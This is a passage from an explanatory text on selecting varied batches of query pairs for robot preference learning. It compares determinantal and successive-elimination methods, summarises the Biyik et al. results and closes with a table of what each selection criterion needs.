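The fourth step is the hard one, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from 200. To measure variety, the program describes each pair by the difference between its clips' features, such as speed and distance from other cars:

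ψ = φ(first clip) − φ(second clip)

Showing a person two pairs with nearly the same ψ means asking nearly the same question twice, even if the clips look different. The simplest method takes the ten pairs with the highest information gain, regardless of similarity. Another groups the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the pair at the centre of each. A variant does the same using only pairs at the outer edge of the set. *Successive elimination* repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and drops the less informative one, until ten remain.

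The determinantal method builds information gain into the table of similarities. In its basic form, the entry for pairs i and j is qᵢ × sᵢⱼ × qⱼ, where q is a pair's information gain and s the similarity between the two. For a batch of two, the determinant is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose two nearly identical queries each have a gain of 0.7 and their similarity is 0.95, which gives a determinant of 0.023. Replacing one of them with a query that has a gain of only 0.5 but a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the determinant to 0.12, so the program would choose the second batch. Raising the gains to a higher power would give more weight to information. To save time, the program builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the one that increases the determinant most.

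Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm. For each task they created 100 artificial users, who answered 60 or 90 queries without error. The determinantal method learned the users' preferences best on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the fifth, landing a spacecraft. Taking the ten most informative pairs came last overall, which shows how much near-duplicates can impair learning.

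Batches also save waiting time. On the four tasks where Biyik and colleagues could measure it, selecting queries one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds per query, while every batch method took about three. The comparison is not quite even, because the one-at-a-time method designed new motions instead of choosing from a prepared pool. But it also had to redo its calculations after each answer, whereas several people can answer a batch at the same time. Larger batches save more time but use less up-to-date information. The researchers suggest starting with small batches, since the program learns most from the first answers.

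The evidence from real people is weaker. Ten people answered 150 queries on each of two tasks, and the program learned sensible driving after about 70 queries. However, these queries came from successive elimination with the older volume removal score, and the study had no comparison group.

Variety helped here but not in the walking experiments by Lee and colleagues, possibly because the reward in the batch study was a weighted sum of a few known features, so ψ captured everything the program could learn from an answer. When the reward model is a neural network, the program has no such list of features and has to measure similarity more crudely.

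These batches were designed only to inform the robot. The clips come from random actions, so a teacher could watch 120 of them without seeing the robot do anything it had learned. A teacher who also has to decide when to stop would need some clips of the current policy, and a quota could reserve places in the batches for them.

### What each criterion needs

The choice of criteria also depends on what data and software the person making the selection has.

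| Criterion | What it needs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A complete list of recordings | Almost none |
| Rollout metric | Outcome sensors, or a model that judges video | One pass through the pool, which is slow with a video model |
| Search for a chosen outcome | A simulator and the probabilities of different situations | One simulated rollout per step, often thousands in all |
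| Ensemble disagreement | Model internals (several trained models) | Training the models, then one prediction from each per candidate |
| Information gain in varied batches | Model internals (a set of possible reward functions) and a distance measure | About three seconds per query with 500,000 candidates |
| Importance | Model internals (Q-values or action probabilities) | Low if the robot already computes them, high if a simulator has to measure the loss |
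| Variety | A distance measure | Grows with the square of the pool's size if the program compares every pair |
| Contrast between two policies | Both policies and a simulator that can restore a saved state | A short extra rollout at each disagreement |
| Examples that teach the robot's goals | A model of the viewer, the robot's reward and a planner or simulator | The best trajectory for every possible goal in every candidate situation |

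A buyer whose supplier keeps the software secret can still use random draws, rollout metrics and variety. In the eight-trajectory pool, this buyer could fill the quota's disagreement-score slot with the longest rollout. The selection would then always include both the near miss and the failure, but only because this robot takes a long time to fail.
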